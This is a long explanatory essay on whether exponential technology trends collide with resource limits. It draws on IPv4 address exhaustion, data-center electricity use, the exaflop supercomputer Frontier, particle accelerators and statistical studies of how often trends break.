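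The drawback is that a device behind a NAT can communicate only over connections it starts. Huston, the chief scientist at APNIC, which hands out addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, says that services unable to work this way have disappeared from the public internet. He thinks this has helped a few very large companies entrench themselves. But few people now want strangers to contact their devices directly, and a NAT gives some protection against attacks.

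The registries also rationed their remaining addresses. By Huston's counts, the average allocation fell from about 12,000 addresses in 2012 to about 440 in 2025. Anyone who wanted more had to buy them from an existing holder. The prices published by one broker were much in line with the theory, at least until 2021. They rose from just under $10 per address before 2016 to between $20 and $25 in 2019 and early 2020, and to between $45 and $60 by the end of 2021.

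Then the price fell, although the supply of IPv4 addresses was fixed. By January 2026 the average was about $22, and one large block sold for $9 an address. Huston's explanation is that Amazon, the largest buyer, had probably bought ahead because it expected prices to keep rising. When the big data center companies had what they needed, they left the market. Traffic that moves to IPv6 also reduces the load on shared IPv4 addresses. More generally, the price of a scarce good can't stay above the cost of a substitute for long, and here buyers had two substitutes, NAT and IPv6. A forecaster who extended the price trend from 2021 would have been badly wrong.

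The market was less successful at moving addresses from low-value uses to better ones. Buyers and sellers have transferred about 342 million addresses since 2012, about 9% of the total, with some counted more than once. The two largest recent drops in the idle stock came when the US Department of Defense announced its old holdings to the network in 2021 and when Amazon began to use addresses it had already bought. But users do pay for scarcity. Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services, matching IPv4* notes that Amazon has charged $0.005 an hour for each IPv4 address since 2024. That is $44 a year, about twice the price of buying one outright.

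IPv6 has meanwhile spread slowly. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) reports that the share of Google's users reaching it over IPv6 hit 50% for the first time this spring. APNIC's own estimate, which weights each country by its number of internet users, was 42%. The Internet Society (2026) gives 73% for France and 72% for India, but 10% for Spain and 4% for Egypt. In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (Bush, 2026), a skeptical network engineer attributes Google's figure to "us humans looking at youtube" and points out that IPv6 was only about 10% of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle. A reader of APNIC's post calculated that adoption has risen by about 10 percentage points every three years since 2018. At that rate, going from 50% to 100% would take another 15 years.

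Address sharing did much to delay IPv6, which engineers had already designed. APNIC says that companies with working IPv4 networks wanted to get the most from money they had already spent, while newer companies such as India's Reliance Jio found IPv6 cheaper. The delay doesn't seem to have slowed the internet's growth. Huston thinks that growth from 2014 to 2016, after the central pool of IPv4 addresses was empty, may have been the fastest on record. Someone forecasting the number of connected devices would hardly have noticed the collision, but direct contact between devices, which IPv6's designers meant to preserve, largely disappeared.

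### Electricity for data centers

In May 1999 Forbes ran an article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills called "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". In the article, which is reproduced in *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999), they estimated that creating, storing and moving 2 megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. *The Computer and the Dynamo*, in American Scientist, quotes their estimates that the internet used 290 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 8% of American electricity, and that adding other computers brought the total to 13%. Huber and Mills thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would need half of the grid's electricity within a decade.

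*Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), a memo from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), replaced several assumptions with measurements and cut the estimate of the internet's electricity use by a factor of about eight. The laboratory's *Energy End-Use Forecasting* page puts all American office equipment at about 2% of electricity use. The correction made the forecast far less plausible, because the internet's share would have to grow 48% a year to get from 1% of the grid to half of it in ten years, compared with 20% a year if it started at 8%. The original figures survived anyway, and in a rebuttal for LBNL (2000), Jonathan Koomey complained that they had reached "the status of conventional wisdom".

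Later forecasters started from better estimates but made a subtler mistake. Masanet and Lei (2020) explain in *How much energy do data centers really use?* that careful counts of the world's data center equipment appeared only every few years, so other researchers filled the gaps by scaling up the last count in line with internet traffic or investment. Some of these extrapolations implied that data centers' electricity use had doubled since 2010 and would keep rising quickly.

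Masanet and four colleagues re-estimated the electricity used by the world's data centers in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020). Koomey, one of the five, gives the results in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (2020). Between 2010 and 2018, the number of compute instances, roughly the number of separate applications running on the world's servers, rose 6.5-fold, while electricity use rose only 6%, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours. Computing grew 26% per year, computing per unit of electricity 25%, and electricity use 0.7%.

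Much of the saving came from using idle machines more fully. Companies had often given each application its own server, which did nothing most of the time but still drew power. Virtualization lets one server run many applications as if each had its own machine. The number of servers rose 30% while applications rose 6.5-fold, so the average server ran five times as many. Servers and storage drives also became more efficient. Storing a terabyte in 2018 took just over a tenth of the energy it took in 2010, but capacity grew 26-fold, so total electricity for storage must still have more than doubled. Most applications also moved from small server rooms to large cloud data centers with much better cooling.

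Several of these savings are limited. The ratio of a data center's total electricity to the part that reaches the computing equipment fell by 25% over the period, but it cannot go below 1. A center that has gone from 2.0 to 1.5 can save at most another third of its electricity this way. A company can move an application out of an inefficient server room only once, and a server that is already busy has no idle time to fill. Of the savings listed, only those from better chips and drives might keep recurring.

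Masanet and colleagues estimated that the savings still available in 2018 could hold electricity use roughly constant through the next doubling of demand. At 26% a year, demand doubles in three years, so the plateau would have ended around 2021. In the United States it ended at least that soon. LBNL's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimates that American data centers used about 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, an increase of 18% a year. AI servers were an important cause of this growth.

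Researchers disagree about how low the plateau was. *How much energy do data centers use?* compares an estimate of 196 TWh for 2020 from Masanet's group with one of 400 TWh from Ralph Hintemann's. Its author helped review 258 published estimates and considers these two groups' global models the only credible ones. A twofold difference in the level leaves much room for disagreement about growth, but hardly enough to make plausible a forecast that data centers would use half the grid's electricity.

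Electricity was also never the binding constraint in these years. Data centers used about 1% of the world's supply, and they economized to save money on power and equipment, not because of a general shortage. The case is good evidence that forecasters can wrongly predict a collision if they extrapolate demand and ignore efficiency gains. It is weaker evidence about how users behave once supply has run out.

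### How long economizing can last

The record gives more support to the claim that users adapt than to the claim that growth slows. Connected devices and data center computing both kept growing fast, and heat did more than memory to slow single programs. A supporter of the view can fairly reply that something was lost in each case, but it was often something a forecaster wouldn't have been measuring, such as the ability of two devices to contact each other directly.

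These were also favorable cases because there was so much waste to remove. *IPv4 Address Markets* quotes a December 1994 document in which Huston warned that inefficient use of addresses, rather than exhaustion itself, was perhaps the main reason for seeking a successor to IPv4. American organizations still hold 44% of allocated IPv4 addresses, or 4.7 per US resident, compared with 0.03 per resident in India. Resources that were cheap for a long time tend to have this kind of waste, but users of a resource that has always been expensive have probably already found the easy savings.

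A forecaster can sometimes estimate the slack in advance and use the formula for one-time boosts to convert it into years of growth. Data centers in 2018 had a factor of two of slack, enough for three years. The slack in addresses is harder to estimate. The average public address now serves about ten devices, and port numbers would allow many more. If the practical maximum were 100 and the number of devices grew 10% a year, NAT could absorb the growth for another 24 years. Huston doubts that it can do so forever and expects the network to fragment eventually. The estimates for data centers and addresses both assume that each new user will need about as much of the resource as the last one, and Masanet and Lei warned in 2020 that this might not be true of AI.

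## The view that a new technology carries the trend on

Supporters of a third view agree that every technology eventually stops improving. They say its progress usually follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. But they expect another technology to take over before the slowdown matters much. The quantity people care about then follows a stack of S-curves, which looks like one steady exponential over a long enough period.

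Proponents of this view think forecasting debates tend to follow the same pattern. Someone extends a rising curve. A skeptic finds that whatever has been driving it has a limit, and predicts a slowdown. The skeptic is right about the limit, since transistors do get hard to shrink and AI companies do run short of good text. Then something neither had considered keeps the growth going, and the quantity ends up roughly where the extended curve put it.

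Supporters of this view argue that nobody can list all the causes of a trend. Strong demand for the result usually keeps many people looking for ways to get it beyond the technologies a forecaster can name. Most of those ways are hard to imagine in advance, so a forecast built from the known drivers will tend to overestimate the obstacles. Supporters therefore give some weight to extending the trend line, even when they can't explain what would sustain it. They accept that extrapolation can go too far. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and a baby that doubles its weight in five months won't keep growing at that rate.

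*The Bypass Principle* (Drexler, 2025) makes a similar argument about AI's effect on the economy. Drexler argues that people give existing obstacles too much weight because the obstacles are concrete, while most ways around them don't exist yet. If AI can't do a whole job, a company can split the job up and automate the parts that AI can do. If the company is too rigid to reorganize, a new competitor can serve the same customers and buy from the same suppliers without copying its internal structure. Drexler notes that automating 90% of a production process could multiply each worker's output by ten, and thinks focusing on the other 10% would be a distraction. But by the same arithmetic, known as Amdahl's law, a second tenfold gain is impossible without dealing with that 10%.

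The bias can also favor the new technology. In the 1960s, the planners of supersonic airliners found the new technology easy to imagine and underestimated the problems that noise and fuel would cause.

### How long the flat stretches last

Critics reply that a forecaster cannot use this argument to predict when the next technology will arrive. Suppose that growth runs at its old rate for T years on each technology, then stops for d years until the next one is ready. On a logarithmic chart, the average slope is T / (T + d) times the old slope. If T is eight years and d is two, the result is 0.8, which just counts as a new architecture. If d is also eight years, it is 0.5, a compromise. A five-year forecast made at the start of an eight-year wait would cover only stagnation.

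The critics' example from AI is the "AI winters", two periods when funding and interest collapsed, usually dated to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000. It is unclear how much progress flattened during them. The strength of the best chess programs, one of the few measures that goes back far enough, rose through both winters without a visible break.

Critics also ask which trends people have in mind when they claim that extending the line "has performed well". A forecast made in 2009 by extending Spain's GDP growth would have done badly over the next ten years. World population is a disputed case, because predictions that its exponential growth would end have a poor reputation even though the growth rate peaked about 60 years ago. Since then the world has added roughly a billion people every 12 years, which is closer to linear growth. Nobody can check the claim until supporters name a class of trends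 and count the failures as well as the successes.

Both sides accept that a ceiling exists somewhere, but early data rarely show where it is. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) gives a recent example. The evaluation group METR measures AI's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In early 2026 a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's data and predicted a plateau, but the next model released was already off the predicted path. The essay still recommends understanding the process behind a trend as the best way to forecast it, which is what the skeptics were trying to do.

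### The exaflop supercomputer

Supercomputers are a good test because a group of experts explained in detail why the trend could not continue. The usual measure of a supercomputer's speed is its result on Linpack, a program that solves a large set of linear equations. *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013), by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, dates the first teraflop (10¹² operations a second) to 1997 and the first petaflop (10¹⁵) to 2008. Speed therefore grew by a factor of 1.87 a year, and at that rate the first exaflop (10¹⁸) would have come in 2019.

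In 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked the computer architect Peter Kogge to lead a study of whether engineers could build an exaflop machine by 2015 that used no more than 20 megawatts (MW). According to the technical paper *Frontier* (2023), the 20 MW limit came from a rule of thumb. A supercomputer cost about $100 million and lasted five years, which came to $20 million a year, and a megawatt cost about $1 million a year. Above 20 MW, the electricity would cost more than the machine.

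A 20 MW machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second can use only 20 picojoules (pJ) for each operation. *The Tops in Flops* (Kogge, 2011) explains why meeting this limit looked hopeless. The arithmetic took about 70 pJ per operation at the time of the study, and engineers could expect to reduce that to between 5 and 10 pJ. But each operation also requires moving almost 200 bits of data between the processor and some kind of memory, often several times. With a conventional design, the total in 2015 would be between 1,000 and 10,000 pJ per operation, so an exaflop machine would need between 1 and 10 gigawatts.

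The group therefore started over. Bill Dally, then at Stanford, sketched a chip with 742 simple cores and 16 memory chips attached directly to it. A machine made of these would fill 583 racks and use 67 MW, while the study's other designs needed up to 155 MW. The 67 MW estimate was optimistic because it assumed that programs would find most of their data close by. Kogge reported that a later study had put the figure nearer 500 MW. In 2011 he thought a practical exaflop machine might not be possible "anytime in the foreseeable future". Slides from the supercomputing center NERSC in 2007 were just as pessimistic about new designs: "Cannot expect exotic architectures to save us from the 'power wall'".

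On May 27, 2022, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, also called Frontier, passed the exaflop mark. TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) reports a speed of 1.102 exaflops. The machine drew 21.1 MW during the run, or 19 pJ per operation. Its total power was slightly above 20 MW, but it met the target of 20 MW per exaflop. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier* gives a higher average of around 30 MW, perhaps because that figure covers more than the benchmark run.

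### What graphics processors changed

An ordinary processor core uses much of its energy to choose and schedule instructions. It fetches each one, predicts which way the program will branch, and reorders steps to avoid waiting, all so that one sequence of instructions runs fast. Designers built the graphics processor (GPU) to do the same calculation for millions of pixels. It sends one instruction to dozens of arithmetic units at once, which spreads the energy used for control across them. It runs at a low clock speed to save power and works on other threads while some wait for memory. Frontier's GPUs also have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, which greatly shortens the distance most data has to travel.

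The study group had also worried about parallelism, because an exaflop machine with a slow clock must do about a billion things at once. The largest application on record in 2009 ran only about 100,000 parallel pieces, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Exascale Computing's Four Biggest Challenges and How They Were Overcome* (2021). GPUs still need parallelism. Frontier has 37,632 GPUs, each with 220 compute units that run 64 threads apiece, for a total of about 530 million threads. At roughly 1 GHz and two operations per cycle, that comes to just over an exaflop. But a programmer only has to divide the problem among the GPUs, and each GPU then spreads its share over thousands of threads.

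All of this was public in 2008. The study mentioned GPUs but did not treat them as a serious option. Kogge's article had a box comparing ASCI Red, the government machine that passed a teraflop in 1997, with Sony's PlayStation 3. Both had a peak of 1.8 teraflops, but ASCI Red used 800,000 watts and the console used 200. Games need less precise arithmetic than science does, so the comparison overstates the console's advantage. China's Tianhe-1A, the fastest supercomputer in the world when the article came out, already used graphics chips.

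Oak Ridge had counted on an Intel chip for its next machine, but Intel canceled the design, and the laboratory settled on GPUs instead. Al Geist, the Frontier project's chief technology officer, called the choice "a big bet at the time".

*A Research Retrospective on the AMD Exascale Computing Journey* (Loh, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes the design proposed in 2012 by AMD, which later made Frontier's processors. Two of its main ideas, computing on GPUs and stacked memory, came from products that AMD was already selling or developing. Others were speculative, including memory that keeps its contents without power, processing inside the memory chips, and optical links from each processor. Frontier's processors use both of the established ideas and none of these three speculative ones. A forecaster in 2012 could not have known which research projects would succeed, but could reasonably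 have guessed that the technologies closest to sale would be used.

### How late it was

Frontier arrived seven years after DARPA's target and three years later than the old trend implied. Planners had moved the date several times. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* (2010) listed delivery in 2018 as one of the main constraints. By 2011, the Department of Energy, which paid for the machine, was aiming for 2019 or 2020, and The Next Platform later reported a range of 2023 to 2025. Kogge and Dally looked back at their study in *Frontier vs the Exascale Report: Why so long? and Are We Really There Yet?* (2022).

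The skeptics' dates were more accurate than the planners'. Kogge (2009), in *Exascale Computing*, estimated that gradual improvements to existing designs would reach an exaflop "at best 2020ish", with limited memory. In 2013 JASON thought that a machine could probably reach an exaflop within 20 MW in six to ten years, but with too little memory for many of the government's programs; it took nine years. Both forecasts came from studying the parts and their limits, the method that supporters of the third view trust least.

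The first thousandfold increase took 11 years and the next took 14, so the new slope is 0.79 of the old one. This is just below the 0.8 cut-off, so the result counts as a compromise. If Frontier had come a year earlier, the result would have counted as a new architecture.

Other measures give a worse result. Frontier cost $600 million, six times the $100 million that defined a supercomputer in 2008, so some of the speed came from a larger budget. In 2011 the Department of Energy wanted 128 petabytes of memory, but Frontier has about 9. More would have been too expensive, as memory already accounts for over a quarter of the machine's cost. On HPCG, a benchmark that depends mostly on moving data, Frontier reaches about 14 petaflops, little more than 1% of its Linpack speed. The record has also grown slowly since, to 1.8 exaflops by November 2025, partly because the AI companies building the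 biggest computers rarely submit them to the list.

### Particle accelerators

Particle accelerators are an older example of a stack of S-curves. In 1954 M. Stanley Livingston plotted the energy of each new accelerator against its date. The points lay close to an exponential curve, and later physicists kept adding to the chart. Sessler (1988) stressed in *New Particle Acceleration Techniques* that it was "the envelope that displays this exponential behavior, not any particular technique".

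The earliest machines pushed particles through a single high voltage, which causes sparks if it gets too high. A cyclotron uses a modest voltage many times. A magnet bends the particles into a spiral, and they get a push every half turn. Faster particles travel in larger circles, so each turn takes the same time and the pushes stay in step. This stops being true near the speed of light, and proton cyclotrons reached their limit at around 20 million electron volts (MeV).

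In the mid-1940s physicists showed that they could change the timing or the magnetic field as the particles sped up, and that the electric field would correct any particle that arrived slightly early or late. This led to the synchrotron, whose magnets form a thin ring instead of a solid disk. In 1952 a group that included Livingston found that magnets of alternating shape keep the beam narrow, which allows smaller and cheaper magnets. Rossi (2019), in *Particle accelerators*, counts both discoveries among the breakthroughs that advanced accelerator technology, along with colliding beams and superconducting magnets.

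For protons in a ring, the energy in trillions of electron volts (TeV) is about 0.3 times the magnetic field in tesla times the bending radius in kilometers. Magnets with iron cores reach about 2 tesla. The superconducting magnets of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) reach 8.3 tesla. With a bending radius of 2.8 km, they allow 7 TeV. Iron-core magnets in the same tunnel would allow only 1.7 TeV.

Colliding beams helped for a different reason. When a fast proton hits one at rest, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, but two beams that meet head-on avoid this loss. The chart therefore plots the energy a single beam would need to produce the same collision with a proton at rest. For two proton beams of E TeV each, this is about 2E² / 0.00094 TeV, so doubling the beam energy quadruples the plotted value. Readers can easily miss this conversion, and the magazine Symmetry had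 to print a correction after leaving the explanation out of its own *Livingston plot*.

In these units, the record rose from about a millionth of a TeV in 1932 to 1,700 TeV in 1987, when the Tevatron near Chicago was colliding beams of 0.9 TeV. It grew by a factor of 1.47 a year, or tenfold every six years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* fits a single exponential to particle energy and finds no jump equal to more than ten years of progress. Each new design took over at roughly the time the old one was reaching its limits, which the critics doubt will usually happen.

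Growth then slowed. The Tevatron's beams never passed 0.98 TeV, and *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve* (beamjockey, 2009) marked the day the LHC beat them with 1.18 TeV. The LHC reached 6.5 TeV in 2015, which the old trend would have reached in about 1997, and its record is now 6.8 TeV. From 1987 to 2022 the growth factor was 1.12, and the slope was 0.30 times the old one. The blog post *Scaling Laws of Particle Accelerators* (alig146) claims that Livingston's trend still applies to today's colliders, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures.

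The Superconducting Super Collider, already under construction in Texas, would have kept to the old trend. It was to have an 87-kilometer ring and beams of 20 TeV, the energy the trend would have reached in about 2003. It needed no new physics, and its magnets were a development of the Tevatron's. But its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion in 1993, and Congress canceled it that October, with more than 20 kilometers of tunnel already dug. CERN could afford the LHC partly because it already had a suitable tunnel from an earlier machine. It has studied a 91-kilometer ring as a successor, but does not expect to collide protons there before the 2070s.

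The cost problem follows from the formula. If magnets stop improving, a tenfold gain on the chart needs a ring 3.2 times as large, and keeping to the old trend would have required an increase of that size every six years. Each earlier design had reduced the cost per unit of energy, but no design since the superconducting magnet has reduced it by nearly enough to continue the trend.

### When a successor arrives

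The supercomputer case suggests that a successor is most likely to come in time if a working version is already in use somewhere. A proposal on paper is much weaker evidence. Sessler thought in 1988 that the next generation of electron colliders would need novel ways to accelerate particles over short distances. Physicists have since built small accelerators that use waves in plasma, but nobody has built a collider this way. An early working version isn't always necessary, because the idea behind the synchrotron appeared only when cyclotrons were already close to their limit.

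Someone also has to pay for the successor. People who bought video games paid for much of the early development of GPUs, and the Department of Energy only had to adapt the result. Symmetry counted more than 17,000 accelerators in operation, many of them in hospitals and industry. But those users don't need record energies, so governments have to cover the whole cost of the largest machines.

Electron colliders had a physical limit as well. *What can we expect from future accelerators*, a paper from a 1981 summer school, noted that one technology, the storage ring, had produced all of their exponential growth. An electron in a ring loses energy as radiation on every turn, and the loss grows as the fourth power of its energy. In the last and largest of these rings, which reached 104.5 billion electron volts per beam in 2000, each electron lost about 3% of its energy per turn. Doubling the energy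 in the same ring would have raised the loss to more than 25% per turn. Straight accelerators avoid this loss, but electrons pass through each section only once, and the electron energy record has stood since 2000.

Computing has much more room. Frontier's 19 pJ per operation is almost 7 billion times the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit at room temperature. An operation on 64-bit numbers involves thousands of bits, but that still leaves a factor of about a million. (Practical limits, such as the voltage that transistors need, are a good deal closer.)

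A forecaster can check in advance whether a candidate technology exists and whether physics allows it, but demand is harder to judge. In 1988 the Super Collider would have passed all three tests, because its technology was proven, it faced no physical obstacle and the president supported it, yet Congress cancelled it in 1993. Failing one test is therefore better evidence that a trend will slow than passing all three is that it will continue.

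## How often trends break, and how well a break can be dated

Each of the three views relies on histories that suit it, and a different choice of histories could make any of them look right. Some researchers have instead gathered data on many technologies and counted the outcomes. They weren't studying collisions as such, but their data help forecasters estimate how often a trend breaks and how precisely anyone could have dated the break.

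### Steps and waits

In a 2005 study of 14 technologies from four markets, the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that performance typically stood still for years, jumped, and stood still again. It did not follow the single S-curve that textbooks describe, so a forecaster could not have relied on watching for the curve to bend. Rival technologies sometimes overtook each other more than once, and sometimes never did.

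Sood, James and colleagues (*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, 2012) extended the work to six markets and compared forecasting methods. In each market they picked the quality that mattered most to buyers, such as light per watt for lamps, and recorded the best product on sale each year. For 25 technologies, they set aside the five most recent years, fitted several kinds of curve to the earlier data, and compared the predictions with the actual results. The errors below are medians on a logarithmic scale.

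| Forecast for the last five years | Median error |
|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 0.45 |
| S-curve (logistic) | 0.27 |
| No change at all | 0.24 |
| Steps and waits | 0.20 |

Giving the models more information, such as the number of competing technologies, cut the step-and-wait model's error to 0.13. The exponential's error fell to 0.30, which was still worse than predicting no change.

The length of the test explains part of this poor result for extending trend lines. The average wait between improvements ranged from just over a year for magnetic storage to almost 20 years for the incandescent bulb, with a median of about four and a half years across technologies, so a forecast of no change will often be right for most of a five-year test. Some of the technologies were also in decline by then, so companies had little reason to improve them. The test also covered single technologies, while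 the third view is about what happens when one replaces another. LCD monitors first passed the older cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and passed them for good in 2001. Someone forecasting only the highest resolution on sale didn't need to know which kind of monitor would have it.

A long flat stretch is weak evidence of a ceiling. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) describes gas-discharge lamps, which stagnated for many years and then regained the lead after almost 20 years.

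In the first of two papers from 1992, Clayton Christensen found that progress on the same disk-drive component leveled off at different points in different firms. Sometimes it slowed because a firm had already forecast that the component was maturing. This suggests that a flat curve can partly reflect a decision about where to invest, and that forecasting a ceiling can help to create one.

The second paper, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), examined changes in architecture, by which Christensen meant how the components are arranged. New firms had an advantage over established ones in architecture, but not in components. Christensen thought the usual picture of one S-curve crossing the next was misleading for architectural changes, because the new firms also had to find new customers. A smaller drive could look like a step backward to anyone tracking only storage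 capacity. This evidence comes from one industry, though an unusually well-documented one.

### Sudden jumps

The largest collection of breaks covers only upward ones. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives. It measured a jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new machine takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in 5, or a jump of 95 years.

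Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more. Twelve (32%) had a jump of at least a century that the researchers also judged a clear departure from a well-defined trend. Such jumps made up about 1.4% of new data points. AI Impacts chose trends it thought were likely to contain jumps, so it treats these figures as a loose upper bound.

The bigger problem for forecasting a collision is that the count can leave out a trend that stops abruptly. For instance, it omits the slowdown in particle accelerators after 1987.

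The count also depends on which curve the researchers fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of large warships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for their faster-than-exponential growth.

Jumps were less common in measures that came close to what people wanted. Among 16 features of products, such as the size of a ship, 13 had a jump of at least ten years. Among six measures that roughly captured a product's purpose, such as the cotton one person could clean in a day, only two did, and neither of those jumps reached a hundred years. The groups are small, but the difference makes sense because a builder who is willing to sacrifice everything else can push one feature a long way. The *Great Eastern*, for example, was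 a very large ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years.

Progress after a jump varied a great deal. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that a jump is often just the start of a faster trend. The highest temperature at which any material was known to superconduct rose by 0.4 degrees a year until 1987, when one new compound brought a century's worth of progress. After that it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. In other cases the jump accounted for nearly all the progress. Egyptian builders went from a 62.5-meter pyramid to a 146.5-meter one in about a hundred years, and nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years.

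A few of the jumps were predictable. The Wright brothers' first airplane flew at about 30 mph, roughly what the fastest ocean liner averaged in 1909, but it had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic because it could not fly anywhere near the 1,600 miles required. Airplanes kept getting faster, and when one had the range, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. Crossing speeds alone would have given a forecaster no warning of this jump, but someone who also plotted the range of airplanes might have had several years' warning. Grace thinks the same was true of intercontinental missiles. So if a single shortcoming keeps a promising technology, such as a new architecture, from competing, its progress on that shortcoming is the trend to watch when estimating its arrival date.

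### Progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, took a different approach. They did not look for breaks at all. They asked how far off a simple extrapolation tends to be, whatever the reason. Their model is

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

where y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, μ is its average yearly change (the drift, which is negative when costs fall) and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a model with a fixed trend line, a bad year leaves no trace, because the cost returns to the line. In a random walk it never returns. Next year starts from wherever this year ended, so the shocks accumulate.

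A forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and projects it τ years ahead. The expected squared error, in multiples of the estimated K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the bracket comes from the accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated drift, which repeats every year. With five past changes, the formula gives 2.4 for a one-year forecast and 60 for a ten-year forecast. The typical error is the square root of these values, so it is five times as large at ten years as at one. With 16 past changes, it is about four times as large.

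Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, including chemicals, solar panels, memory chips and beer. From each past year, they forecast up to 20 years ahead using only the five most recent changes, for a total of 6,391 forecasts. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but squared errors were about double what it implies, because a year of fast progress tends to follow another. Adding one parameter for this momentum made the model consistent with the data.

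In Farmer and Lafond's main test, longer histories gave better forecasts, up to the longest they tried, 16 yearly changes. If lasting breaks were very common, old data would often make forecasts worse, and shorter histories would do better. The record does contain breaks, and because the model doesn't treat them separately, the forecast errors already include their effects. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be a little slower than predicted. There are fewer data at that range, but slower progress is what we would expect if some trends run into limits.

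For example, the cost of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year, with K at 0.15. The model therefore forecasts that the logarithm of the price will fall by 1.7 between 2013 and 2030, an 82% drop in price. With the extra parameter for momentum, the standard deviation of that forecast is about 1.03. Panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 only if the error exceeded 1.65 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 5%.

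Dividing the error by the drift converts it into years. An error of 1.03 at a drift of 0.10 a year is about ten years of progress, so the date at which the price would reach a given level was uncertain even though its direction was nearly certain. For a level that the trend should reach in ten years, the typical error is about seven years for solar panels and four for memory chips, whose price fell by 36% a year. Fast trends pass any given level quickly, which makes the date easier to predict, but their greater volatility removes most of this advantage. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were also more erratic, with K at roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement.

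Knowing how much an industry will produce is some help in principle, but it would seldom have warned a forecaster that a cost trend was about to change. Under Wright's law, the most familiar explanation of such trends, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) compares forecasts based on Wright's law with forecasts based on time alone. In the vast majority of cases, both erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

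### The technologies that dropped out

Data like these overrepresent technologies that survived. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen over the whole record. This is reasonable for studying improving technologies, but a forecaster partway through the record can't apply the same filter. One of the 13 they dropped was nuclear power, whose cost per unit of electricity rose. In 1960 anyone would have called it promising, and for several decades experts' forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by about a factor of three.

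The data were already selected before the filter was applied, because few people keep 20 years of prices for a product that failed after five. Also, 39 of the 53 are chemicals and metals, and many of those series come from a book published in 1972, so they end before the 1973 oil crisis made many chemicals more expensive to produce. Farmer and Lafond mention that scarcity may have affected some of their series, but they did not separate those from the rest. Their error ranges are a good starting point for a trend with no known obstacle. A forecaster who has a specific reason to expect a collision should use a wider range and a lower central estimate.

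This selection helps explain why extrapolation looks so much better here than in the contest where forecasting "no change" nearly won. The two groups also measured different things. A factory can make the same lamp a little more cheaply every year, so costs may fall steadily while the best lamp on sale stays the same.

### Two ceilings that fit the same data

Some forecasters try to do better by fitting an S-curve and reading off its ceiling. The standard S-curve is the logistic, y = L / (1 + (L − 1) × e^(−rt)), which starts at 1, grows at a rate r and levels off at L. The table shows two logistic curves that start out doubling every year, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other with a ceiling of 10,000.

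| Year | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 10,000 | Lower curve is behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 3.99 | 4.00 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 1.3% |
| 5 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 2.7% |
| 6 | 60.2 | 63.6 | 5% |
| 8 | 204 | 250 | 18% |
| 10 | 506 | 929 | 46% |
| 15 | 970 | 7,662 | 87% |

After five years the quantity has grown about 31-fold and the curves are less than 3% apart. Few measurements of technology are accurate enough to detect that gap. The forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate, which makes the curves even harder to tell apart. If the lower curve's growth rate r is 0.8% higher, at 0.699 instead of 0.693, the two curves stay within about 1% of each other for all five years.

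The estimated ceiling is therefore very sensitive to the latest point. In year 6, a measurement that is 5% too low can move the best estimate from 10,000 to 1,000. People who refit the curve every year will keep announcing that the trend has reached a limit or escaped one, when they have seen only ordinary noise.

Any exponential trend will almost certainly level off eventually. A population of 1,000 people growing by 0.9% a year, for example, would match the number of atoms in the observable universe in about 20,000 years. The date is much harder to predict. A ceiling ten times as high delays the halfway point by 3.3 doublings, which is only 17 months for something that grows 5× a year, as training compute has. But plausible ceilings often differ by far more than a factor of ten. The most efficient supercomputers of 2022 used about a million times the physical minimum energy per operation,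 which leaves room for about 20 doublings in efficiency.

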